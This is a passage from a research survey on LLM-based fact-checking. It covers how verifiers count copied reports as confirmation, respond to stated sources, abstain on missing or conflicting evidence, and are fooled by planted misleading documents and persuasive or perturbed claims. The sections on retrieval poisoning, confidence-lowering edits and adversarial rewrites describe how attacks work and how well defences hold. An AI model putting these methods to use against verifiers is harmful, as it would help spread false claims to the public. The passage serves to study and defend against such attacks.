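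Testing both orders stops position from favouring one document, but position bias can still hide other preferences. A model that always believed the first document would give every passage a win rate of exactly 50%, so the study would find no effect of source or style. Schuster, Gautam and Markert found a milder version of this effect, in which stronger position bias tended to accompany weaker preferences for particular sources (rank correlation −0.4). Models may therefore respond to sources more strongly than the averages suggest.

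*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) also found order effects when evidence arrived one piece at a time. Developers can measure the effect on their own verifier by reversing the order of the documents and counting the verdicts that change.

In Wan and colleagues' tests, a passage's length, measured by its number of different words, was unrelated to its win rate, and a more confident tone had a neutral or negative effect. These results concern the wording of the evidence, and persuasive wording in the claim itself may have a different effect.

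### Copies of the same story

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% were close copies of an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and would have missed many copies whose match was outside it. The usual causes were agency stories, shared ownership and syndication.

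To test whether models treat copies as confirmation, Metales and colleagues wrote 80 false claims about invented people. Because the people were invented, the models had almost no evidence beyond the reports in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of these claims that each model accepted. Each report came from an invented outlet, except in the last row.

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
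|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three reports in different words | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Three copies, with a table of their origins | 42 | 88 | 49 | 1 |
| Three copies from Reuters, AP and BBC News | 69 | 55 | 100 | 50 |

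A copy adds almost nothing to the report it repeats, so the first two rows should be nearly equal. Instead, Llama's acceptance rose by 65 points and phi4's by 69. Gemini Flash accepted almost every claim after one report, which left little room for a rise, and Gemini Pro's increase was not statistically significant. The error here is counting the same report several times. Accepting a false claim is not in itself an error, because the models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. Giving the models a third option, "unsure", did not remove the effect. phi4 accepted 33% of the false claims after one report and 96% after three copies.

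Gemini Pro made the best use of information about where the reports came from. It accepted none of the claims when a note identified the copies as a single source, and only 1% when a table listed the same original story for each. But the researchers supplied this information, and a real web page may not disclose that it is a copy. Someone who wants a false claim to look confirmed can also easily reword it, and Gemini Pro accepted every claim when the three reports used different words. It still accepted 36% when a note explained that these were rewrites of one story.

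Schuster, Gautam and Markert found that repeated text affected models' preferences far more than the number of sources did. The 13 models they tested normally preferred a value from a government agency to one from a social media user. When the table with the user's value appeared twice, under two different usernames, all 13 switched to that value, and their preferences shifted by 33.9 percentage points on average. The shift was almost as large, 30.0 points, when both copies carried the same username. When a single table listed both users as its sources, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models still preferred the government's value.

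Both studies tested Llama 3.2 3B, with different results. In the first, which asked the model to judge one claim true or false, it accepted no false claims when all three copies came from one outlet. In the second, which asked it to choose between two values, it followed a single repeated source. Because the tasks differ, results on repetition from question answering may not carry over exactly to fact-checking.

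*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark, GroupQA, on which several paraphrases of one argument could outweigh distinct arguments for the other side in a model's judgment.

### Counting each source once

Schuster, Gautam and Markert told models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let repetition influence the answer. This weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original preferences. Training worked better. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without repeated tables, and also prompted it to consider credibility. The effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference between sources.

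The instruction can also do harm, because reports from one source are not always copies. Two papers on the same clinical trial may analyse different outcomes, for example. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, worked out how much such reports should count. In their test, a source issues three reports, each correct with probability *r* = 0.65. If all three agree and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability that they are right is:

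P = *rʷ* / (*rʷ* + (1 − *r*)*ʷ*)

Here *w* is the number of independent reports that the three are worth. It depends on how strongly their errors are correlated.

| Correlation between reports | Worth in independent reports (*w*) | Correct probability | Probability if counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 3.00 | 86.5% | 65% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74.1% | 65% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 68.8% | 65% |
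| 1 (exact copies) | 1.00 | 65% | 65% |

Counting once is right only in the last row. Shao and colleagues gave four commercial models 2,976 cases of this kind, each with two sources and three reports from each source. They stated in the prompts how reliable and how closely related the reports were. In all 744 cases with independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly, which raised their mean squared error against the correct probabilities by 0.044. The rule's own error is about that large, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly perfect. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 of the 744 cases but became slightly more accurate. Claude Haiku 5.5 became less accurate when errors were independent and more accurate when the reports were exact copies.

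A fact-checker rarely knows how correlated two news reports are, so the strong results of Opus and Sol on these puzzles may not extend to ordinary evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) studies a more realistic case, medical claims backed by several publications. It treats a second paper from the same trial as possible extra detail but not as independent confirmation. Models gave the second paper too much credit even when they could recognise that it came from the same trial.

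A developer can also remove copied reports before giving the evidence to the model. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and kept one report from each group of detected copies. The share of copied false claims that phi4 accepted fell from at least 57% to 9%, and Llama's fell from at least 56% to 7%. Filtering also lowered the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama.

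Comparing the text catches ordinary reprints but missed all 600 rewrites by three language models. A second test, which checks whether a report names any people, places or organisations that the earlier report did not, caught most of those rewrites. When the rewrites also contained invented details, phi4 still accepted 34% of the false claims. The second test also caught only 17% of the real articles that journalists had derived from another report. Neither test helps when separate outlets agree to spread the same false claim without copying each other.

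### Who the source claims to be

Schuster, Gautam and Markert built their test from 7,440 pairs of conflicting values and four kinds of invented source: government agencies, newspapers, social media users and named individuals. All 13 models preferred a value with a source to one without. Overall, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, and 11 of the 13 models preferred both to social media users and named individuals. All the models tended to prefer newspapers with a higher circulation and users with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only small effects.

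It is fairly reasonable to believe a civil registry over a stranger about someone's date of birth. A follower count is a weaker reason to believe a source, since people can inflate it. But the models could judge each source only by its label, so the experiment measures how they respond to a stated source, not whether they can tell a real registry from a page that claims to be one. A working verifier can attach the web address it fetched a page from, which is much harder to forge than a name in the page's text. A more useful experiment would make the address and the text conflict, for instance by giving a page from an unknown address a heading that names a statistics office.

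Some results suggest that labels have a limited effect. In Metales and colleagues' test, replacing the invented outlets with Reuters, AP and BBC News did not make any model accept more copied claims, and phi4's acceptance rate fell from 90% to 55%. A false note describing the three copies as independent reports did not significantly raise any model's acceptance rate either.

Kawada and Kellis tested the effect of a source's form. In one of their examples, a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the answer is 127. They describe how a model weighs the proposed answer against its own with this equation:

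log-odds after = *w* × (log-odds before) + (push from the evidence)

By the rules of probability, *w* should be 1, meaning the model keeps its own view in full and adds the evidence to it. On arithmetic, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models measured. If *w* is 0.4, a model that at first thinks 127 is nine times as likely as 137 will then think it only about 2.4 times as likely, even before the calculator's report is counted as evidence. *w* was lower when the number was presented as tool output than when it came in a user's sentence. Preferring tool output is reasonable if only the software can produce it, but risky if text on a web page can imitate it.

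Asking a model to assess its sources may not help much, because its judgments don't always affect its answers. On logic puzzles, Kawada and Kellis's models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them separately. Wan and colleagues found that a model's rating of a passage on its own did little to predict whether the model would side with that passage over a conflicting one. When Schuster, Gautam and Markert asked models directly which source was more credible, the reply significantly contradicted the model's behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons.

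### Dates and model-written text

The models in *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) were more confident and more accurate when evidence was presented as the latest information than when it was presented as older. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, however, dates alone did little to stop models from following outdated guidance. Favouring recent evidence makes sense for facts that change, such as an unemployment rate, but less so for a date of birth, and the date on a page is easy to alter.

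There is less evidence on whether a model believes text more readily when another model wrote it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert cite a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues that found such a preference, and two other results are consistent with it. Wan and colleagues found that Llama 2 slightly preferred passages that a language model would find predictable, as model-written text tends to be. Kawada and Kellis found that models adopted errors typical of themselves more readily than errors typical of others. A web page written by a similar model could therefore contain the mistakes a verifier is least likely to notice. This is still a guess for fact-checking, because these experiments used question answering and reasoning problems.

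### Misleading documents among the evidence

If verifiers favour pages that are relevant and repeated, someone could publish misleading pages with those features. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022) tested this on fine-tuned FEVER verifiers in *Fact-Saboteurs*. Hiding the true evidence mostly changed verdicts to Not Enough Information, while adding false evidence could change a verdict from Refuted to Supported. Adding false evidence worked even when the true evidence stayed in the collection, though it seldom worked against true claims. The verifiers read only the five highest-ranked sentences, so the false sentences may sometimes have pushed out the true ones.

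Verifiers based on large language models read more and can search several times, but misleading evidence can still change their verdicts. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two such systems, DEFAME and InFact, on AVeriTeC claims. Both split a claim into smaller questions and search for evidence on each. For each claim that a system had judged correctly, the researchers added misleading documents equal to 1% of the evidence collected, or about eight documents among 823. DEFAME reversed 42.4% of its verdicts and InFact 46.0%. Including changes to Not Enough Information or Conflicting Evidence, 55.8% and 65.3% of the verdicts became wrong.

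Misleading documents made up 1% of the collection but 65% of the evidence that DEFAME retrieved and 25% of the evidence that InFact retrieved. Search selects documents for relevance, and these documents were highly relevant.

Some of the reversals may be random, since the main comparison has no second run without added documents. The weakest documents tested reversed 17.8% of DEFAME's verdicts and 14.6% of InFact's, which are rough upper limits on the noise. The systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, although He and colleagues report that the attack also works with Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

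Splitting the claim gave some protection against an older, more general kind of misleading document. When these documents made up 8% of the collection, they reversed 57.4% of the verdicts of a simple system that searched for the whole claim, compared with 42.4% for DEFAME and 45.3% for InFact, which split it. The newer documents reduced this advantage, reversing 65.7% of the simple system's verdicts, 63.6% of DEFAME's and 59.9% of InFact's.

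### Filtering the evidence

He and colleagues tried three defences at the 1% level. Checking a paraphrase of the claim lowered the share of reversed verdicts only to 39.4% for both systems. Removing tightly grouped documents, on the theory that misleading ones resemble each other, lowered it to 26.0% for DEFAME and 26.6% for InFact. Against the older documents, the same filter cut DEFAME's reversals from 33.5% to 10.0%. Filtering out unnaturally worded text is unlikely to help, because the misleading documents were about as fluent as the genuine ones.

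*Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) presents GLAD, a filter that looks for sentences unlike the rest of the evidence in meaning and vocabulary. The tests cut 20 retrieved sentences to 10, so discarding half at random would have removed about 50% of the misleading ones. GLAD removed 70% to 86%, which is better than chance but still left 14% to 30% in the evidence. An earlier filter, TrustRAG, removed 54% to 72%. Another, RAGDefender, did worse than chance, removing 27% to 38%, although its developers had reported a detection rate of 94% against a different kind of attack.

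On LIAR-RAW, a set of claims with six possible verdicts, misleading sentences lowered the verifier's F1 score from 0.266 to 0.133 with one search model, and GLAD raised it back to 0.239. Using GLAD on clean evidence made almost no difference. But the verifier was a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, and Qazi and colleagues added misleading sentences only to its training evidence. The scores therefore show how bad evidence affects what a verifier learns, not how a prompted model would judge a claim given such evidence. The detection rates are more relevant to prompted verifiers because they depend on the documents and the search.

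The two kinds of filter rest on opposite assumptions. GLAD removes sentences that differ from the majority, while the filter He and colleagues tested removes documents that are too similar. GLAD's approach makes sense when only one retrieved page is misleading, because that page is likely to differ from the rest. When most of the retrieved documents are misleading, as in DEFAME's case, the one that differs may be the only accurate report.

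## Do models hold back when evidence is missing or conflicting?

A fact-checker should sometimes decline to call a claim true or false, which researchers call abstention. Suppose someone claims that a new bus lane halved road deaths in a city. A search might return only irrelevant pages about bus fares, or partial evidence, such as the number of deaths after the lane opened but not before. In both cases the verdict should be Not Enough Information, and a better search might settle the claim. But if police records show that deaths fell by half and hospital records show no change, further searching may not help, and the fact-checker should report that the sources disagree.

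### What FEVER and AVeriTeC test

FEVER is a poor test of how a verifier handles irrelevant evidence. According to *AMREx* (2024), a paper on explainable fact verification, FEVER supplies evidence only for Supported and Refuted claims. Anyone testing a verifier on the Not Enough Information claims therefore has to choose the text. Random sentences are easy to rule out because they are about something else, while search results may include pages that settle the claim. FEVER also has no label for conflicting sources.

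To build AVeriTeC, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) collected 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. One annotator turned each fact-check into questions and answered them from web pages, published before the claim where possible. Another annotator, who had not seen the fact-check, gave a verdict based only on the questions and answers. When the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps, and the researchers discarded claims that still produced disagreement.

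The fourth label, Conflicting Evidence, covers claims on which sources disagree and cherry-picked claims, which are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. It applies to 6.3% of the test claims, and Not Enough Information applies to 6.2%. A verifier could therefore avoid both labels and lose little accuracy. When new annotators repeated the work on 100 claims, their agreement with the original verdicts was 0.619 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Schlichtkrull and colleagues do not report agreement separately for each label.

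The line between partial and sufficient evidence is also a matter of judgment. In one example, a claim says that half of a group had been vaccinated by 1 February, and the evidence gives 33% for the day before. An annotator may choose Refuted because such a jump in one day seems unlikely. A stricter annotator could choose Not Enough Information because no source gives the figure for 1 February.

### The hardest labels

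The first AVeriTeC system used BERT to mark each answer as supporting, refuting or irrelevant, and labelled a claim Conflicting if it had both supporting and refuting answers. With gold evidence, its F1 scores were 0.74 for Refuted, 0.59 for Not Enough Information, 0.48 for Supported and 0.15 for Conflicting. It used the Conflicting label too often because BERT marked answers that only added context as refuting.

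Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, report that no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on either Not Enough Information or Conflicting. Poor search may partly explain this. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, removed search by giving four newer models the gold evidence for 285 claims (150 Conflicting, 35 Not Enough Information, 50 Supported and 50 Refuted). The table shows the results in percent.

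| Model | Supported and Refuted claims judged correctly | Conflicting claims judged correctly | Conflicting claims called Supported or Refuted | Not Enough Information claims called Supported or Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.0 | 61.3 | 29.3 | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.0 | 63.3 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 79.0 | 37.3 | 48.0 | 28.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 21.3 | 20.0 |

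Three of the models did much worse on Conflicting claims than on Supported and Refuted ones. Mistral did better on them, but it also labelled 18% of the Supported and Refuted claims as Conflicting. The last column covers only 35 claims, so Terra's 8.6% represents three wrong verdicts.

The prompt made the task easier than usual by describing when to choose Conflicting, instructing the models not to reduce such cases to Refuted, and including three worked examples, all with the answer Conflicting. When a prompt only named the four labels, the models labeled 59% to 64% of the Conflicting claims Supported or Refuted. A developer who adds a Conflicting label without explaining it should expect results closer to these. Xu also turned off extended reasoning or kept it to a minimum, so the results don't show whether more reasoning would help.

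The models ranked differently on a second dataset, which Xu built by joining VitaminC passages that support a claim to passages that refute it. There, gpt-oss-120b made the fewest errors on conflicting evidence, and three of the four models erred more often when evidence was insufficient than when it conflicted. Some of those conflicts are really updates, because the passages come from before and after a Wikipedia revision.

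Some of these verdicts may also not be errors. One AVeriTeC claim says that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a caution about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. Three older models, voting as a panel, answered Refuted with an average confidence of 96%. The dataset's label is Conflicting, but many fact-checkers would probably accept Refuted with a note about those patients. Xu planned an independent review of the labels but did not complete it.

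### Models that see the conflict but still pick a side

A model may call a Conflicting claim Refuted because it missed the supporting evidence, or because it found that evidence and still gave a one-sided verdict. To find out which, Xu showed each model the same claim and evidence in a new conversation and asked whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, with a quotation for each. Among the Conflicting claims that they had called Supported or Refuted, GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides in 29 of 44 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. Among the one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, Terra reported both sides in only 7.5% and Sonnet 5 in only 11.6%. The question was not a reliable test of the other two models, which often found no conflict in claims they themselves had labelled Conflicting.

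The question may point the model towards a conflict more strongly than the original prompt did. In a separate experiment, the models listed the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. This lowered the number of Conflicting claims labelled Supported or Refuted from 44 to 27 for Terra, from 45 to 33 for Sonnet and from 72 to 58 for gpt-oss-120b, but raised it from 32 to 37 for Mistral. In 18 of Terra's 27 remaining cases and 23 of Sonnet's 33, the model's list included evidence against its verdict.

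A model that notices evidence on both sides may reasonably give a verdict other than Conflicting if it judges one side much stronger. However, models don't always have good reasons for judging one source stronger.

### Removing the evidence in rounds

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models withdraw a verdict when the evidence for it is removed. The test used only Supported and Refuted claims, because those labelled Not Enough Information would have needed a separate search. Each model received a claim with numbered sentences and returned a verdict and the numbers of the sentences it relied on. The researchers then deleted those sentences and asked again, for four rounds. A model that judges by the evidence should switch to Not Enough Information once the decisive sentences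 are gone.

Llama 3 8B did not always hold back when evidence was missing. It correctly labelled the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London as Supported, citing the first sentence of the evidence. After the researchers removed that sentence, it gave the same verdict and cited an unrelated one.

The share of accuracy that survives round *r* is:

*g*(*r*) = (accuracy after round *r*) / (accuracy before any removal)

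The table gives, in percent, accuracy with all the sentences present and the share that survived. The shares are calculated from the sensitivity scores reported by Deng and colleagues. Climate-FEVER is a set of climate claims checked against Wikipedia.

| Verifier | FEVER accuracy, all sentences | Share left after one round | Share left after four rounds | Climate-FEVER accuracy, all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
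| GPT-4o-mini | 87 | 45 | 22 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81 | 25 | 2 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83 | 33 | 5 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 56 | 32 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96 | 89 | 89 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REAL training | 96 | 1 | 0 | 75 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that models without fine-tuning rely more on knowledge from training than on the evidence, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. FEVER's annotators marked enough evidence to decide each claim, but not every relevant sentence, so an unmarked sentence may still have justified the verdict after the first round. By the fourth round, Gemini and Qwen had abandoned nearly all their verdicts, but GPT-4o-mini and Llama kept a substantial share, which is harder to explain by leftover evidence.

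The result for ordinary fine-tuning may also reflect the training data, which contained no claims labelled Not Enough Information and so did not teach the model to abstain. The model was still right about 86% of the time after the first removal, but RoBERTa had scored 79% on FEVER's Supported and Refuted claims without any evidence. Give-away phrases in the claims could therefore account for much of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, and stored knowledge and leftover evidence could add to it.

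Deng and colleagues propose a training method called REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning). The model sees each training claim twice, once with all the sentences and the correct verdict, and once with the evidence removed and the answer Not Enough Information. Before the evidence is removed, three other language models look for supporting or refuting sentences that the annotators missed, and the researchers add to the evidence any that most of these models agree on. Otherwise the second version might still contain evidence, and the training would teach the model to ignore it.

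After this training on FEVER alone, Llama abandoned nearly all its verdicts on FEVER after the first removal of evidence, and between 92% and 96% of them on three other datasets. With full evidence, it was about as accurate as the ordinarily fine-tuned model on FEVER, SciFact and Check-COVID, but almost 10 points less accurate on Climate-FEVER. Every claim in the test starts with sufficient evidence, so the test cannot show how well the model handles the partial evidence that a real search returns.

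*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) tests something closer to partial evidence by deleting or altering some of the sentences in fact-checking articles. Almost all the claims were labelled Refuted. On English claims, Llama 3.1 8B was 80.0% accurate with the articles intact. In the milder of two settings, deleting the sentences most similar to the claim lowered accuracy to 55.8%, and altering them lowered it to 22.1%. Shah counts every answer except Refuted as wrong, but Not Enough Information may be right after the deletions. If the altered sentences now support the claim, Supported may also be right, at least for a verifier that must judge by the articles alone.

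### Knowledge from training

A large language model may know whether a claim is true before it reads any evidence. In 2023, Schlichtkrull and colleagues asked ChatGPT, without a search engine, about a claim that a cup of dandelion greens contains 535% of the daily recommended vitamin K and 112% of the vitamin A. It correctly answered Supported, but cited a US Department of Agriculture statement that does not exist.

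Models have become better at judging claims without evidence. In *ClaimCheck* (2025), GPT-4o scored 53.2% on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims when it received no evidence, less than the 61% it would have scored by always answering Refuted. InFact, which gives the same model web documents, scored 72.4%. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 AVeriTeC claims. The model judged 51 correctly from the claim alone, 55 with gold evidence and 24 with evidence from a word-matching search.

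Opus therefore scored lower with the poor search results than with no evidence. The results may have misled it, or it may have answered Not Enough Information because they didn't settle the claims. Answering that way would be correct for a verifier told to judge by the evidence, although it would count as an error under the dataset's labels. The reported accuracy doesn't distinguish the two explanations. The 81% without evidence is probably due partly to memory, as Lu and Setiawan concluded about Qwen3's score on the same dataset.

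Pavlíček and colleagues tested the simplest case, in which none of the evidence in the prompt is relevant. They gave open models 300 AVeriTeC claims with questions and answers written for other claims. The models still chose a verdict other than Not Enough Information for 7% to 14% of the claims. Pavlíček and colleagues do not count all these verdicts as errors, because the models may have reached some correctly from memory. Deng and colleagues found far more persistence after one round. The two tests use different models, but it is also easier to notice that a passage is about another subject than that a relevant document is missing one sentence.

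Whether a model is wrong to base a verdict on its memory when the evidence is insufficient depends on how the verdict will be used. A journalist who must show readers why a claim is false cannot cite a model's memory, which may also be out of date. A company that checks statements against its own contracts needs a verifier that ignores what usually appears in other contracts. But a platform that only wants to decide which posts a person should look at first could reasonably use remembered facts, especially stable ones such as a country's capital. Memory can also protect a verifier from a forged page. A system could report evidence and memory separately, for instance by stating that the sources it found do not settle the claim but the model's stored knowledge suggests it is false.

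### Choosing when to answer

A verifier can also abstain when its confidence is low, which researchers call selective prediction. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = (claims decided) / (all claims)

accuracy on decided claims = (claims decided correctly) / (claims decided)

The table shows results for an invented verifier on 100 claims. The last column uses a penalty of 5 for each wrong verdict and 1 for each claim passed to a person.

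| Lowest confidence accepted | Claims decided | Correct verdicts | Accuracy on decided claims | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 100 | 80 | 80.0% | 100 |
| 70% | 90 | 75 | 83.3% | 85 |
| 85% | 70 | 63 | 90.0% | 65 |
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 95.0% | 70 |

The strictest threshold gives the highest accuracy, but it passes so many claims to people that the 85% threshold costs less overall. If a wrong verdict cost 20 units instead, the strictest threshold would be best. The method works only if the verifier's more confident verdicts are more often right.

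Xu tested this on the panel of three older models, which stated a confidence with each verdict. On Supported and Refuted claims, the stated confidence differed from the actual accuracy by only about 7 points on average. But the panel called 113 claims in the full sample Supported or Refuted and got 35 of them wrong, mostly because the correct label was Conflicting. Requiring an average confidence of 90% removed 18 of these errors along with 13 correct verdicts. This is better than discarding verdicts at random, but 16 of the 28 errors on Conflicting claims remained. The panel's average confidence was 90.2% on those 28 claims and 93.3% on the claims it got right, a gap too small for a threshold to separate them well.

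The probability a model assigned to the word for its verdict was no better as a signal. It never fell below 99.998% in 279 responses. The model had already written out its reasoning, and the verdict only repeated the conclusion.

### Confidence under small edits

A confidence threshold is also less useful if harmless edits to the input change the stated confidence. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested this mainly on Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, using question answering instead of fact-checking. Their software searched for synonyms, typing errors and other small edits that would lower the model's stated confidence. Across the models, datasets and prompts, replacing words with synonyms lowered confidence in 29.3% of cases, by an average of 18.5 points in those cases. It also changed 22.2% of previously correct answers. A mixture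 of random synonyms, swapped words and deletions lowered confidence in 42.5% of cases and changed 42.0% of previously correct answers, though deleting a word can change what a question means.

These figures come from a deliberate search for damaging edits, so ordinary rewording should do less harm. The effect also varied with the prompt. On one dataset, synonyms lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence only from 94.7% to 94.4% when it gave an answer and a number directly. When it had to state a confidence for each step of its reasoning, the average fell from 69.5% to 62.4%. The steadier prompt is not necessarily better, because a confidence threshold does little to separate reliable answers from unreliable ones when the model almost always states about 95%. Most of the defences that Obadinma and Zhu tried had no effect or made matters worse.

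The attacks lowered confidence, which in fact-checking would usually lead to more abstention. This could benefit someone spreading a false claim, because a platform that labels claims only when the verdict is confident would leave the claim unlabelled.

### Abstaining too often

A verifier that always answered Not Enough Information would never call a true claim false, but it would be useless. Some models give that answer too often. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave models the annotated evidence mixed with irrelevant passages, a 9-billion-parameter model judged 186 of the 300 claims correctly, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family judged only 156 correctly. The larger model abstained far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide. A more elaborate procedure, which used several model roles to propose and check quotations, abstained on almost half the claims and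 got 153 to 164 right.

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested models on scientific claims. When Qwen3 answered Supported, it was right 94% of the time, but it found only 63% of the supported claims. About a quarter of its Not Enough Information verdicts were wrong.

A model that abstains too readily can also appear to use evidence well. In the tests by Deng and colleagues, Gemini and Qwen gave up their FEVER verdicts most readily when evidence was removed, but on Climate-FEVER they judged only about half the claims correctly with all the evidence present. They rarely confused Supported with Refuted in later rounds, so most of these errors were probably abstentions. Llama lost 10 points on the same dataset after REAL training, possibly for the same reason, since Climate-FEVER supplies isolated sentences from several articles and the model had learned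 to abstain when a directly relevant sentence was missing. Misspelled claims can also push verdicts towards Not Enough Information, even when the evidence is complete.

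## How effective are adversarial claims written by language models?

The first attacks on claim verifiers relied on templates and word lists, which work only on certain sentences and sometimes produce ungrammatical ones. A language model can reword any claim fluently and easily write many versions of it. For example, suppose the evidence supports the claim that the Sydney Opera House opened in 1973. A model could write a counterfactual claim, which changes the fact and therefore the label, such as that it opened in 1965. It could also write an adversarial rewrite, which keeps the fact and the label but changes the wording to try to cause the verifier to make a mistake.

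If either kind ends up with the wrong label, the test may count a correct verdict as an error.

### From templates to GPT-4o

Liu and colleagues describe a 2019 attack that used GPT-2 to blend facts from several sources into one claim. Unlike Thorne and Vlachos's rules, GPT-2 was not tied to fixed sentence patterns. The fact-checking systems of the time failed to find the evidence for these claims, so the systems' FEVER score was zero even when they gave the right label.

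Schuster and colleagues wrote the pairs in their symmetric test set by hand. In 2024, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write similar pairs in Chinese, and a strong Chinese verifier's accuracy fell from 86.69% on the original dataset to 57.84% on the new pairs. They take the drop as a sign that GPT-4 can write harder pairs, but BERT had lost almost as much accuracy on the handwritten set. Because the languages and verifiers differ, the comparison suggests only that GPT-4 did about as well as the human writers.

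*LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system by Chen, Huang and Dhingra. It uses a fact-checker's responses to guide GPT-4o in introducing errors into claims, such as a wrong name or date. The resulting claims are counterfactual, but they are meant to fool the fact-checker.

### Generated claims as training data

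Labelling claims by hand is slow, so developers also train verifiers on generated ones. The main difficulty is making sure each claim has its intended label. *EXPLAIN, EDIT, GENERATE* (2023) generates counterfactual claims for multi-hop verification. It produces ten candidates for each original claim, uses an existing verifier to label them against the original evidence, and keeps those whose label differs from the original claim's. This removes many faulty claims, but it also discards good ones that the verifier mislabels, which may be the most useful for training. *Mining the Explainability and Generalization* (2024) trains a language model as a verifier on claims made this way and gives the model hints about which detail changed.

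Generated data does not always help much. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Health Fact-Checking with LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, had a language model write pairs of texts and claims from health documents and added them to the training data of a BERT verifier. The F1 score rose by up to 0.019 on one dataset and 0.049 on another. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports a significant improvement on hard benchmarks from generated multi-hop examples, with no loss on other datasets. Liu and colleagues report that training on generated false claims beat Schuster and colleagues' re-weighting on the symmetric test set. A method that subtracts the output of a claim-only model did better still, by at least 5.85 points.

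*CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) used generated claims for both training and testing. A language model wrote general statements of law from summaries of 3,299 US Supreme Court cases, and a model from another family checked them against the summaries. For the Refuted label, a model turned true statements into plausible false ones. The first versions averaged 212 characters and contained many conditions, so a verifier could have recognised false claims by their length. A second pass cut the average to 108 characters. FEVER had a similar cue in the words "did not", but the CaseFacts researchers removed theirs before publishing the data. Other cues may remain, and training a model on the claims alone would help to find them.

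People then reviewed 638 of the claims that had passed the automatic checks and approved 574, or 90%. They approved only 44 of 59, or 75%, of the claims based on a decision that the court later overruled. They did not review the 5,794 training claims, so perhaps a tenth of those are unclear or wrong.

GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 60.0% of the 500 test claims from memory and on 57.4% with a web search. Always answering Supported would have scored 56%. The difference is only 13 claims, but it is still a poor result that the search didn't help. Putta and colleagues attribute this to loosely related cases in the search results. Training a search model on the generated claims raised the share of relevant cases that it ranked first from 29.5% to 53.6%. The gain may be smaller on claims that people write, because the same process produced the training and test claims.

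### Persuasive wording

Leite and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrite true and false claims from FEVER and FEVEROUS using techniques familiar from propaganda. The rewrites were meant to keep the facts. The techniques included appealing to popularity or authority, attacking a reputation, shortening the claim into a slogan, and making it vague. They began with 23 techniques and dropped the eight that most often changed the label.

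They fine-tuned three verifiers, RoBERTa, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and also tested Llama 3 8B as a prompted verifier. All had to answer true or false. The table shows their percentage accuracy on FEVER with gold evidence. For the prompted Llama, the results for spelling noise, synonyms and paraphrases are available only as a range.

| Change to the claim | RoBERTa | Llama, fine-tuned | Mistral, fine-tuned | Llama, prompted |
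|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 89.3 |
| Spelling noise | 86.9 | 84.7 | 87.9 | 81 to 86 |
| Synonyms | 84.5 | 81.5 | 83.3 | 81 to 86 |
| Paraphrase | 91.2 | 86.7 | 87.6 | 81 to 86 |
| Persuasion, random technique | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
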